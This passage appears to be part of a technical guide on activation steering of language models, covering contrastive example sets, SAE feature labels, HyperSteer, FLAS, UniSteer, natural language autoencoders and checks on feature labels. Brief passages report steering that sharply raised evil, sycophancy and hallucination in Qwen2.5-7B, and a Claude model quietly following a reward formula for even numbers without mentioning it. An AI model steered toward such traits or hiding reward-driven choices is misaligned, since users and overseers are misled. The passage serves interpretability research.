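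Pushing a model towards a desirable trait did not reliably produce good answers either. When Wu and Henriksson had Qwen3-4B answer school exam questions, all seven edits towards the opposite traits lowered the quality of the answers, with some of the largest drops coming from the edits for "serious" and "factual". They concluded that such edits often disrupt the model in general instead of adjusting its style.

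### When the examples differ in more than the trait

A small calculation shows how length gets into an edit. Suppose that one direction in the model's activations tracks how warm a reply is, and that a second direction, perpendicular to the first, tracks how long it is. The translator has two warm and two cold examples:

| Example | Warmth | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warm reply 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Warm reply 2 | 5 | 7 |
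| Cold reply 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cold reply 2 | 1 | 4 |

The warm replies average (4, 6) and the cold ones (1, 3), so

v = (4, 6) − (1, 3) = (3, 3)

This edit adds equal amounts of warmth and length, three units of each at *α* = 1 and 1.5 of each at *α* = 0.5, so no choice of strength gives the warmth without the length. More examples of the same kind would shrink the difference in length if it were due only to chance, but they don't help if the warm replies are longer on the whole.

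The remedy is to change the examples. If the cold replies were as long as the warm ones, with length values of 5 and 7, their average would be (1, 6) and the edit would be

v = (4, 6) − (1, 6) = (3, 0)

In a translator based on features, the original four examples would cause the same problem, but it would be easier to see. A feature for warmth and a feature for long answers would both separate the groups by three units, so the edit set would probably include both. The manager could spot "long, detailed explanations" in the list and delete it. In a persona vector, the manager wouldn't notice the same component until the replies got longer. This visibility is the main practical argument for edit sets, although it assumes that the label describes the feature correctly.

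Steering can change the length of a model's replies. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) built a vector from instructions such as "Provide a long answer", and the model's outputs grew longer as the steering strength increased. Some extra length may be unavoidable in the support assistant, since acknowledging a customer's problem takes a few words, so the company's specification allows replies to change in length by up to 15%.

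#### Where the differences come from

Automated example writers are often designed to make the paired responses differ in style as well as in the trait. *Curveball Steering* (2026) describes one that tells a language model to write the neutral response in formal language without embellishment, and the positive response in language that strongly signals the trait. The researchers had Claude refine these instructions to make the two responses as different as possible. A large contrast makes a direction easier to find, but with these instructions the direction for every trait would also include a shift from plain to emphatic writing. An edit meant to make the model modest could also make it emphasize its modesty.

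Pairs made from hand-made templates can also differ in more than the intended feature. To find a direction for formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The two also differ in medium, recipient and probably length.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the harm an accidental difference can do. For ten concepts, they sorted the example instructions into five topics. One set of examples kept the natural mix of topics, while in another set of the same size about 90% came from a single topic. From each set they computed an edit by averaging the activations for a concept and subtracting the average over all concepts.

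The score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the lopsided one. It ran from 0 to 2 and combined the concept with fluency and instruction following. The lopsided edit had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the over-represented topic, so it was mostly about that topic. When the researchers removed the topic's direction from the edit, the score rose to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss. A set with 90% of its examples on one topic is extreme, but a translator that writes all its "warm" examples as replies to bereaved customers would come close.

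#### Removing them

Removing a direction like this requires knowing what the accidental difference is, but Xenos and colleagues propose a filter that works without that knowledge. It compares the target concept's examples with those for all the other concepts, keeps the part of the edit that lies along directions where the target's examples vary more, and discards the rest. On the lopsided set, the filtered edit scored 0.543. However, the filter depends on the other examples. If they were all about equally long, it could not identify length as irrelevant to warmth.

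It is simpler to prevent unintended differences between examples from the start. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) did this for edits that push a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". GPT-4o wrote two lists of clues for each example. The lists shared clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", and differed only in clues that pointed to one of them, such as "teller" or "bonds". The researchers discarded pairs of lists that differed in length by more than two tokens, gave the answer away, duplicated other pairs or failed other checks. About 130 of the 500 pairs for each combination of words remained. A translator that doesn't filter its generated examples probably uses many pairs that similar checks would reject.

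*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomised whether A or B showed the behaviour in multiple-choice examples, because otherwise the edit could make the model prefer a letter. The equivalent for the support assistant would be to include some short warm replies and some long cold ones, and to use the same customer messages for the warm and cold replies.

Using a better model to write the examples does not replace this. *PERSONA* reports that larger models write slightly better contrasting prompts, as measured by how strongly the resulting edits make a model express a personality. An edit that also makes every answer longer could score very well on that measure.

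An edit set also lets a person check the features after the comparison. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to data for training models. It uses statistical tests to find SAE features that differ between the preferred and rejected responses in a dataset, then shows them to a user, who decides which ones the model shouldn't learn. This process found unwanted patterns in a widely used public dataset, including some that made the trained model easier to talk out of its safeguards. A translator that works from examples could use the same review. Before setting any strengths, it could show the manager the 20 features that best separate the warm and cold replies and ask which belong to the request.

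### Search against examples

The January 2025 experiment that produced the broken forest story also compared the two ways of choosing features. It used ten goals, such as "be professional" and "be creative", with 30 prompts for each: twenty on general subjects, five that suited the goal and five that made it hard to achieve. Auto Steer used examples to build one edit for each goal. In the other method, Goodfire's label search returned the ten features closest to the goal, and Llama 3.3 70B chose three of them and set their strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated every output from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

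On the 70B model, the edits Llama chose from the search results generally did better than Auto Steer's on both ratings, even though Llama had only the features' labels and Auto Steer had evidence of how the features behave on real text. Llama could reject a feature whose label had nothing to do with the goal. Auto Steer's statistical comparison keeps any feature that happens to separate the examples, including unrelated ones.

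The experiment can't show that this is the reason, because the two methods differed in how they set the strengths as well as in how they chose the features. Llama may have picked smaller values. A fairer comparison would tune the strengths of both methods' features with the same optimiser. The advantage also appeared only on the larger model, and a single language model did all the rating. The project took a week, and its goals were chosen more or less arbitrarily. Plain prompting matched or beat both methods on most goals.

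No larger study has settled whether having a language model review the candidate features helps. Sprejer and colleagues later measured how much accuracy a model loses under Auto Steer, but they compared it only with prompting and with a combination of the two. Outsiders can no longer repeat the original comparison because Goodfire withdrew its SAE demo and programming interface in February 2026. For now, it is reasonable to think, tentatively, that the review helps.

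### Tools available now

Goodfire's dictionaries are still available, although the service has ended. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues released them for both Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025), and Farhang and colleagues used the one for the 8B model. However, Farhang and colleagues searched the labels through Goodfire's interface, so anyone repeating the work would need to build a replacement.

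Neuronpedia is the easiest public tool to try. Users can search labels, move sliders, upload a vector computed from contrasting examples, and compare the edited model's replies with the unedited model's. Neuronpedia's guide describes no mode that turns a sentence into a complete edit, so users still have to translate their request into an edit themselves. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for people who run their own models, is similar. Users can search the labels by describing a concept in plain language, and users then choose the feature themselves. The code for ConceptViz is also public.

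Goodfire now sells Silico, a research tool for training and debugging models. Using it is a much bigger commitment than typing "be more empathetic" into a box. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an agent that plans and runs experiments, with access on request. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price for companies as $1,000 per user per month.

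A company could build something like Auto Steer today by having a language model write matched examples, using an open dictionary to find the features that separate them, and having a second language model check the labels and remove features that don't belong. The company would also have to write its own code for setting the strengths.

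## Systems that generate the edit directly from text

Some systems use a trained network to turn a typed request directly into the numbers to add to the model's activations, without looking up any features. The manager of the broadband company wouldn't have to match labels or supply warm and cold replies, because the network has already learned from thousands of other requests how a phrase should change the activations. But the manager also wouldn't get a list of features to check.

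### HyperSteer

A hypernetwork is a network whose output becomes part of another network. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained one to write steering vectors for Google's Gemma 2. It takes the request *s* and the user's prompt *x* and returns a vector Δ, which the system adds to the residual stream at layer 20 for every token:

h′ = h + Δ(s, x)

The hypernetwork is a modified copy of Gemma. The version for the 2-billion-parameter model has 22 layers and about as many parameters as the model it steers. The hypernetwork processes the request, and at every layer it also uses the activations that the user's prompt produced in the steered model. A small final network then turns the activation of the request's last token into Δ.

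In the main version, nobody shows the hypernetwork a correct vector. Each training example consists of a request, a prompt and a suitable response written by GPT-4o-mini. The steered model predicts that response token by token, and the loss is

L = − Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, Δ)

where *yᵢ* is the response's *i*-th token. Training adjusts the hypernetwork so that Δ makes the response more probable, and leaves Gemma's own weights alone. The team used about 16,000 requests from AxBench, a public steering benchmark, with 72 prompts for each, or more than a million examples.

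To test the result, GPT-4o-mini gave each reply 0 to 2 points for carrying out the request (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply with 1, 2 and 1 points scores 1.2, and a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. On 500 requests that were not in the training data, HyperSteer averaged 0.608 with the 2B model and 0.934 with the 9B model. On training requests paired with new prompts, it averaged 0.742 and 1.091. The best earlier steering method in the comparison, which needs separate training for every request, scored 0.509 and 0.630. Plain prompting did better than HyperSteer on the unseen requests.

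HyperSteer's score on unseen requests rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training requests. This suggests that it handles a new request well when it has learned from similar ones.

Access to the user's prompt also mattered a lot. A version given only the request scored 0.373 on unseen requests with the 2B model. But with this access, "warmer" produces a different vector for each customer's message, so a test on one message checks only one of the many edits the request will cause.

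Vectors for different requests resembled one another more than expected. Sun and colleagues attribute this to shared templates and sentence structure, such as the many requests that begin with "references to". If this explanation is right, rephrasing a request could change the edit even when its meaning stays the same.

### Flows in place of a single vector

HyperSteer still makes one addition in one step. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace this with FLAS, which moves an activation in several short steps and works out a new direction before each one. The network that supplies the directions is a *velocity field*. For any activation *h*, time *t* and request *c*, it returns a direction and a speed, much as a chart of ocean currents does for a position at sea. One step is

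hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

where *N* is the number of steps and *T*, the total flow time, acts as the strength. The default is three steps and *T* = 2, so each step covers two thirds of *v*. If *v* were the same direction *d* everywhere, three steps would add 2*d*, which is ordinary steering at strength 2. A fixed vector is therefore a special case of a flow, and FLAS differs from it only as far as *v* changes along the way.

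Using a single step lowered the score on unseen requests from 1.015 to 0.837 on the 2B model. In a version trained with ten steps, the later steps pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.7), but the early steps had little in common with them (below 0.25). The change also varied from token to token. The average similarity between the changes at two positions was 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

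FLAS was trained on the same collection of requests as HyperSteer, with the same kind of loss. Jin and colleagues added a penalty for giving different requests similar directions, because the network could otherwise drift towards using one direction for every request. Even with the penalty, every path began in a shared direction before turning towards one specific to its request.

That shared start could be a change common to all the training responses, such as GPT-4o-mini's way of writing. In one published example, the unedited Gemma uses headings and bullet points to explain why city dwellers can't see the stars, while the edited model answers in running prose. The request was for numerical references and did not mention layout. One example is weak evidence, but if the guess is right, every FLAS edit has a side effect unrelated to the request.

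A flow that depends on the current activation can also fail on activations unlike those it was trained on. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that FLAS raised the score for the requested concept by 1.06 points on English prompts but by only 0.47 on prompts in four other languages. HyperSteer raised it by about 0.8 points on both.

#### UniSteer

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a flow, but trains it to learn which activations occur in text that fits a description, such as "Be helpful". Its training doesn't check what those activations make the model write next, whereas FLAS learns which changes make a model write the desired response.

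It learns by turning random noise into activations. For a real activation *a₁* and a random one *a₀*, training picks a point on the straight line between them,

aₜ = (1 − t) a₀ + t a₁

and teaches the network to predict the velocity *a₁* − *a₀* from that point and the description. After training, following the flow from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 produces an activation that suits the description.

To make an edit, the system takes the model's current activation and follows the flow back to *t* = 1 − λ, using a description of the current text. It then follows the flow forward to *t* = 1, using a description of the target. λ sets the strength of the edit. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the system returns the activation all the way to noise before rebuilding it. Some image editors similarly blur a picture with noise and redraw it from a new caption.

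The description of the current text is therefore also part of the specification. If two people ask for "warm" replies, but one calls the assistant's current replies "cold" and the other calls them "neutral", they may get different edits.

UniSteer can greatly change a model's character. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average score for three undesirable traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) from 5 to 82 out of 100, counting only replies that scored above 40 for coherence. It helped much less with requests that combine several constraints. When prompts contained up to ten constraints, the share of replies that met every constraint a program could check rose from 10.4% to 13.1%. With up to five, it stayed at 21.5%.

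These results are also weak evidence of how well the system handles unfamiliar requests, because Shi, Zhang and colleagues designed the training data to cover every type of attribute in the tests. For each model and benchmark, they tuned another setting that exaggerates the effect of the description, trying values from 5 to 70. The broadband company would have to find its own value for "warmer".

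### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic developed another way to turn text into activations while trying to read activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two altered copies of a model. The first, the *activation verbalizer* (AV), receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the *activation reconstructor* (AR), tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Together they compress and rebuild an activation, as an SAE does, but the compressed form is English text.

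The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where *z* is the text that the verbalizer wrote for *h*. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with a smaller error more likely. In the three Claude models that the team studied, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

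This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text degenerated into garbled words while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The explanations still contain false details. In its plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic says it reads them for their themes and confirms findings by other methods.

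A text doesn't determine a single activation either. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, model the range of activations compatible with an explanation. Training a reconstructor to minimise squared error pushes its output towards the average of that range, which the language model may never produce.

#### From an edited explanation to a direction

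Once a network can turn text into an activation, a person can change the text and see how the activation changes. The edit is the difference between two reconstructions:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

The system then rescales Δ to a chosen fraction *α* of the current activation's length, ‖h‖, and adds it:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Suppose *h* is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the reconstructor turns the original text into (3, 5) and the edited text into (5, 5). Then Δ is (2, 0). At *α* = 0.5, the edit adds 5 units in that direction, giving (11, 8). If a more thorough rewrite made Δ twice as long, the result would still be (11, 8), because rescaling removes the difference in length. Writing "extremely warm" instead of "warm" can therefore change the direction of the edit but not its size.

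Subtracting one reconstruction from the other probably helps because errors common to both cancel. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some support for the approach, since word-analogy tests showed that these autoencoders map activations to text in a compositional way.

#### The rabbit and the mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit several times at the line break, before the model began the second line.

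The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They computed Δ from the two versions and added it only at the line break. One edited completion read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

At an *α* of 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But the edit succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and one included a bracketed note about its own humour. The edit removed the old rhyme more reliably than it gave the model a coherent new plan.

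The team suggests that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the team applied it at the layer where earlier work had found the rhyme plan. So the same edited text can work or fail depending on where the system applies it.

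#### Rewards and penalties

The edited text in the couplet experiment contained the word "mouse", so the direction may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's explanation of the token that closes the formula, averaged the resulting differences over five explanations, and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edited words did not name the answer, so the edit must have done something other than promote a word from the text.

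Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) proposes a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with the same content. The result would then show that the activation influences the choice, but not that it is a belief. The weaker reading is enough for a translator, since a person who wants odd numbers gets more of them either way. The fragility of the result is a bigger problem. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the unedited model chose even numbers, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

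#### A reusable edit

Both experiments changed a single token in a single text. A request such as "make the support assistant warmer" requires an edit that works in any conversation. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a reusable edit to stop the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B from checking its work unnecessarily.

The verbalizer's explanations end with a prediction of the text that comes next. Vitenko collected explanations from points where the model was about to express doubt and replaced that ending with a prediction that the solution would simply continue. Applying this edit once, at low strength, reduced the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector reduced it only to 94.1%. At points where the model was unlikely to express doubt, the opposite edit raised the share from 8.8% to 35.1%.

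Vitenko then averaged 35 such edits from one solution into a fixed direction and added it at paragraph breaks in other problems. On a school mathematics test, the model wrote 45.8% less and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, its accuracy fell by 7 points, and it switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, although the edited text did not mention language.

The direction also did more than remove doubts. Vitenko compared it with a direction computed from contrasting activations, at a setting where each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that began with doubt. The direction from edited text cut the median length of the reasoning by 55%, compared with 27% for the other. Opposite wording also didn't reliably produce the opposite behaviour. A fixed direction built from the "doubt" edits failed to add doubt, although reversing the "continue" direction did add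 it.

Vitenko didn't test whether the verbalizer's explanation was necessary. If two hand-written sentences worked as well, a person could type "the reply is curt" and "the reply is friendly", and the reconstructor would generate the edit from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention, as future work, training a reconstructor to produce steering vectors from descriptions, and name HyperSteer as the closest precedent.

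### What replaces the list of features

These methods avoid two problems of searching feature labels. The translator doesn't choose a feature, so a wrong label can't lead it to the wrong one. A request also doesn't need its own dictionary feature, so people can ask for combinations and shades of meaning that no single label covers.

The cost is that a person has much less to inspect before trying the edit:

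| Method | What the person writes | What changes in the model | What the person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | A request | One vector for each prompt | The request |
| FLAS | A request | A different change at each token | The request |
| UniSteer | Descriptions of the current and target text | A partly rebuilt activation | The two descriptions |
| Edited explanation | Changes to a description of an activation | One vector | The text before and after |

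HyperSteer's vectors are as hard to inspect as persona vectors. An edited explanation is easier to review because the manager can see which words changed. But those words show only what someone asked the reconstructor for, and Vitenko's direction had effects that the words did not describe.

Unusual requests are also harder to recognise when a network generates the vector, because it returns a vector for any sentence, including sentences far from everything in its training data. A label search, by contrast, returns poor matches for something missing from the dictionary, and a person may notice that they are poor. The company could run the generated vector through an SAE to see which features it resembles, but it would then depend on labels again.

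### How training data gives a phrase its meaning

The training data also depends on labels. AxBench took its requests from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAE features for Gemma 2. HyperSteer and FLAS were both trained on about 16,000 of these requests, and UniSteer used a smaller AxBench set for its fine-grained concepts. Jin and colleagues kept the Gemma requests even when they trained FLAS for a Qwen model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the labels limit the quality of their requests, and suggest collecting requests from people instead.

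A label that misdescribes its feature does little harm here, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training responses from the words of the label. But the labels also determine what kinds of requests the translators are trained on. Most are topics, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "phrases related to employment contracts and compensation specifics", so a network trained on them may treat a trait such as warmth as a topic too.

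FLAS can apply a request too literally to suit the user's question. In one published example, the request was "numbers and their related formatting in data representation", and the user asked how to look after a wooden table. The edited model numbered the tasks: "1 for oil application, 2 for cleaning the surface, 3 for polishing". GPT-4o-mini gave the answer full marks for the concept.

The other example paired the question about the stars with the request "numerical references or identifiers". The edited model wrote that people might see 75 stars in rural areas, although thousands are visible in a dark sky. The answer scored 1.2, above FLAS's average, because none of the three ratings covers accuracy. A support assistant with the same fault could fill its replies with invented prices and dates.

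GPT-4o-mini also judged the results, so any misreading of a phrase could affect both the training and the test. Sun and colleagues also raise the concern that the judge may favour text from the same model. In their evaluation, Yang, Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training responses, but took the requests from the same collection of labels. Their evaluation is therefore a better check on the writing model's habits than on whether these translators understand traits.

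UniSteer includes more requests about behaviour, because its roughly 270,000 training examples also come from collections on personality, helpfulness and harmlessness. Short templates turned the labels in those collections into commands such as "Be evil." The meaning of "Be helpful" therefore depends on which responses were labelled helpful in the original collection. Those labels may not suit a broadband company, where a helpful reply sometimes has to refuse a refund.

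The reconstructor in natural language autoencoders first learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had asked Claude to list what a language model would use to predict the next words of a passage, and about 95% of the passages resembled ordinary training text rather than conversations with an assistant. Because the reconstructor learned from descriptions of texts, "The reply continues in a friendly tone" will probably work better than "be warmer", which is less like what it has seen. Vitenko similarly modelled the replacement sentences on the verbalizer's own style.

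The company can partly make up for the missing list by examining the training data. Before using a translator like HyperSteer or FLAS, it could find the 20 training requests closest to "warmer" and read the responses paired with them. If those requests are mostly about mentioning emotion, the manager should expect replies like "Empathy is at the heart of our service."

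## Checking that a feature does what its label says

The first entry in the broadband company manager's edit set for a warmer assistant is "the assistant acknowledges the user's frustration", at a strength of 0.3. The label seems to fit the request, but a language model wrote it after reading texts on which the feature was active, and probably nobody has checked what the assistant writes when the feature is turned up. The same label could end up on a feature that responds to angry customers, one that responds to the word "frustrating", or one that makes the model apologise. Only the last would be useful in this edit, and apologising isn't quite what the manager asked for.

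### How labels are written and scored

Automated labelling has two stages. First, a language model describes the texts on which a feature is most active. Then a language model that sees only this description predicts how active the feature will be on each token of some new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predictions and the measured values:

score = corr(predicted activation, measured activation)

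*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023. Researchers have since applied it to millions of SAE features.

The score depends on which passages are in the test. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on every word that begins with "coff" and 0 everywhere else, and its label is "references to coffee". On two mentions of coffee and three unrelated words, the predictions are 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which match the measurements exactly, so the score is 1. If the sample also contains the word "coffin", where the prediction is 0 and the measured value is 10, the score drops to 0.71. "Coffee" is a much more common word than "coffin", so a random sample would probably miss the mistake.

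Even a label with a perfect score describes only when the feature is active. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested whether the score also predicts the effect of turning the feature up. They took 300 labelled features from a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and steered with each one on three prompts. GPT-5.1 judged that the text had moved towards the label in 6.3% of cases. The rank correlation between a label's score and its steering success was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

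The researchers steered every feature at the same strength, so some edits may have failed because they were too weak or too strong. They also trained a second dictionary with a penalty on large weights, which eliminated about nine tenths of the features. Among the remaining features that got a usable label, steering succeeded in 13% of cases. The correlation rose to 0.14, which is still far too low for a translator to rank features by their label scores.

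### A word mistaken for a concept

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested features of Llama 3.1 8B that they had found through public labels. One feature near the end of the model was labeled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the token "coff". The researchers turned this feature down and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unedited model had written about a coffin, but the edited model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

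The edit therefore suppressed a string of letters and left the idea of a coffin intact. It might well also suppress the word "coffee" without removing the idea of coffee. A feature labelled for Morocco had the same fault, as it was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

Another feature was labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it was also active on exposure in photography. With the feature turned down, the model wrote that a photographer can adjust settings to change "the way a picture looks" instead of writing about exposure. Similarly, a support assistant could have a feature labelled "customer care" that responds to the word "care" even in a reply that asks someone to take care with a hot router.

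Other features behaved as their labels suggested. A different coffee feature, in layer 18, was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee. The good and bad features had almost the same label, so a manager reading the list could not have told them apart. Ronge and colleagues offer these cases as examples and don't estimate how common each kind is.

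### Several features with nearly the same label

Where a small dictionary has one feature, a larger dictionary often has several, which is called *feature splitting*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. Ideally, each of the eleven would cover a distinct part of the subject and have a label that names that part.

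Ronge and colleagues tested five features in layer 18 whose labels all mention coffee. For each label, they picked ten words or phrases that should suit it better than the others, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". Each list should have produced its strongest response in its own feature, but only two of the five did. The words chosen for "references to coffee and its cultural significance" produced a stronger response in three of the other features than in the one with that label.

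The most misleading of the five labels was "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The feature was active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone.

Different features can also have the same label. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 are all labeled "references to coffee", but they respond to different words and change the model's output in different ways. An edit set should therefore include each feature's layer and number beside its label, so that readers can tell later which feature the company tested.

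Splitting also affects which features a translator finds. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* ranked features by how well they separate two sets of examples, then combined the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from the next hundred. Some of these mixed sets steered the model better than the top 100 features did, probably because the fragments of a split concept can rank far apart.

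Their remedy starts with the best-ranked features and adds the features whose directions are most similar to those, giving less strength to the less similar ones. It raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons they report, across two models, three tasks and four ways of ranking, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them. A company would have to weigh that gain against the length of the list, since few managers will read a hundred labels, let alone test them.

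### Features that miss part of their concept

A feature can also stay inactive on texts that plainly contain its concept. One known cause is *absorption*. Suppose an SAE has one feature for coffee and another for espresso. Espresso is a kind of coffee, so the SAE could represent a mention of it with both features. But training penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and it can use only one here by building the coffee direction into the espresso feature. The coffee feature then stays inactive on mentions of espresso.

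*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) summarises earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, who found this gap in the dictionaries of real language models and could not remove it by changing a dictionary's size or sparsity. The gap matters most for edits that turn a feature down. If the general feature for bureaucratic language is off wherever a specific feature for legal disclaimers is on, turning down the general feature will probably leave the disclaimers unchanged.

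Something similar may explain why, in the coffee study, a feature labelled "words related to coffee" was active on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on none of the other coffee terms. Ronge and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, and a poor label would produce the same result.

They also found the opposite fault in a feature labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", which was active on almost 97% of all tokens. A check that used only texts about climate change would have given the feature a perfect score.

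### The wrong sign

A direction and its negative lie on the same line. When researchers look for the feature that matches a known direction, they usually take the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so a match of −0.95 counts as much as one of 0.95. But an edit that adds the feature with a similarity of −0.95 pushes the model in nearly the opposite direction from the known one.

Bal made this mistake while auditing features in a tiny artificial model and published the details. The steering code always pushed in the positive direction, but one feature matched its target with a weight of −0.82. The model's last step replaced negative values with zero, so in simplified form the output was

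output = max(0, −0.82 α)

This gives 0 at *α* = 1 and 0.82 at *α* = −1. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the feature had no effect, when it had a strong effect in the other direction.

In the same model, steering along an SAE feature's direction could change something that the SAE feature never detected. The model had to store more features than it had dimensions, so it placed some pairs at opposite ends of one line. The SAE learned a single feature for each such line. Because an SAE feature can't take negative values, it was active for one member of the pair and never for the other. Turning the SAE feature off therefore did nothing to the second member. Pushing the activation opposite to the SAE feature's direction raised the second member strongly and barely affected anything else.

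In Bal's well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that passed a strict similarity test were never active when their concept was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of 18 were never active. The abstract's much higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and counts every matched pair, including many that failed the similarity test. These results come from a toy setting, but an audit of a public dictionary for GPT-2 found the same problem in one of the seven features that passed a looser test. It also found that one feature was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

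### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues give a way to measure whether a feature is a detector, a steering direction or both, and it takes little compute. They first multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that normally turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the direction promotes most directly, and they form a list *L*.

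The *input score* compares *L* with the tokens that activate the feature. For each of 20 to 100 sentences, the researchers note the token on which the feature is most active. Call the set of these tokens *T*. Then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

The *output score* measures how far the edit promotes the tokens in *L*. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and look at its predictions for the next token with and without a strong edit. In each case they take the highest-ranked token from *L*, with rank *r* and probability *p*, and compute

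P = (1 − r/V) p

S_out = P(with the edit) − P(without the edit)

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and the list for one feature includes "sorry", "apologies" and "regret". Without the edit, the highest-ranked of these is at rank 400 with probability 0.0001, so P is 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006. With the edit, "sorry" rises to rank 2 with probability 0.3, so P is 0.998 × 0.3 = 0.2994. This gives a high output score of about 0.3. If the edit had moved the best token only to rank 300 with probability 0.0002, the score would have been 0.00008, and the feature would be nearly useless for steering even if it detected apologies well.

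The feature for the word "primary", whose output degenerated into "school school school", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The hair feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. In the two Gemma models the team studied, high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third.

Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, which seems to conflict with Ronge and colleagues' finding that steering was most controllable in the middle layers of Llama. However, the two studies used different models, and the output score counts only words that a feature promotes directly. A feature in the middle layers may also affect the output through later layers.

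Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The average number of times the characteristic words appeared in each generated text, initially between 0.5 and 0.6, rose by about 0.4. A threshold of 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference. Some improvement was to be expected because the output score and this measure of success both count words from *L*.

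A high output score doesn't confirm the label, because the label isn't used to calculate the score. A feature labelled "warmth" that promotes "heated" and "oven" would score very well, even if the user wanted a friendlier tone. Features that score high on both measures can also mislead. One such feature responded to the word "contact", and turning it up made the model write "lenses" over and over.

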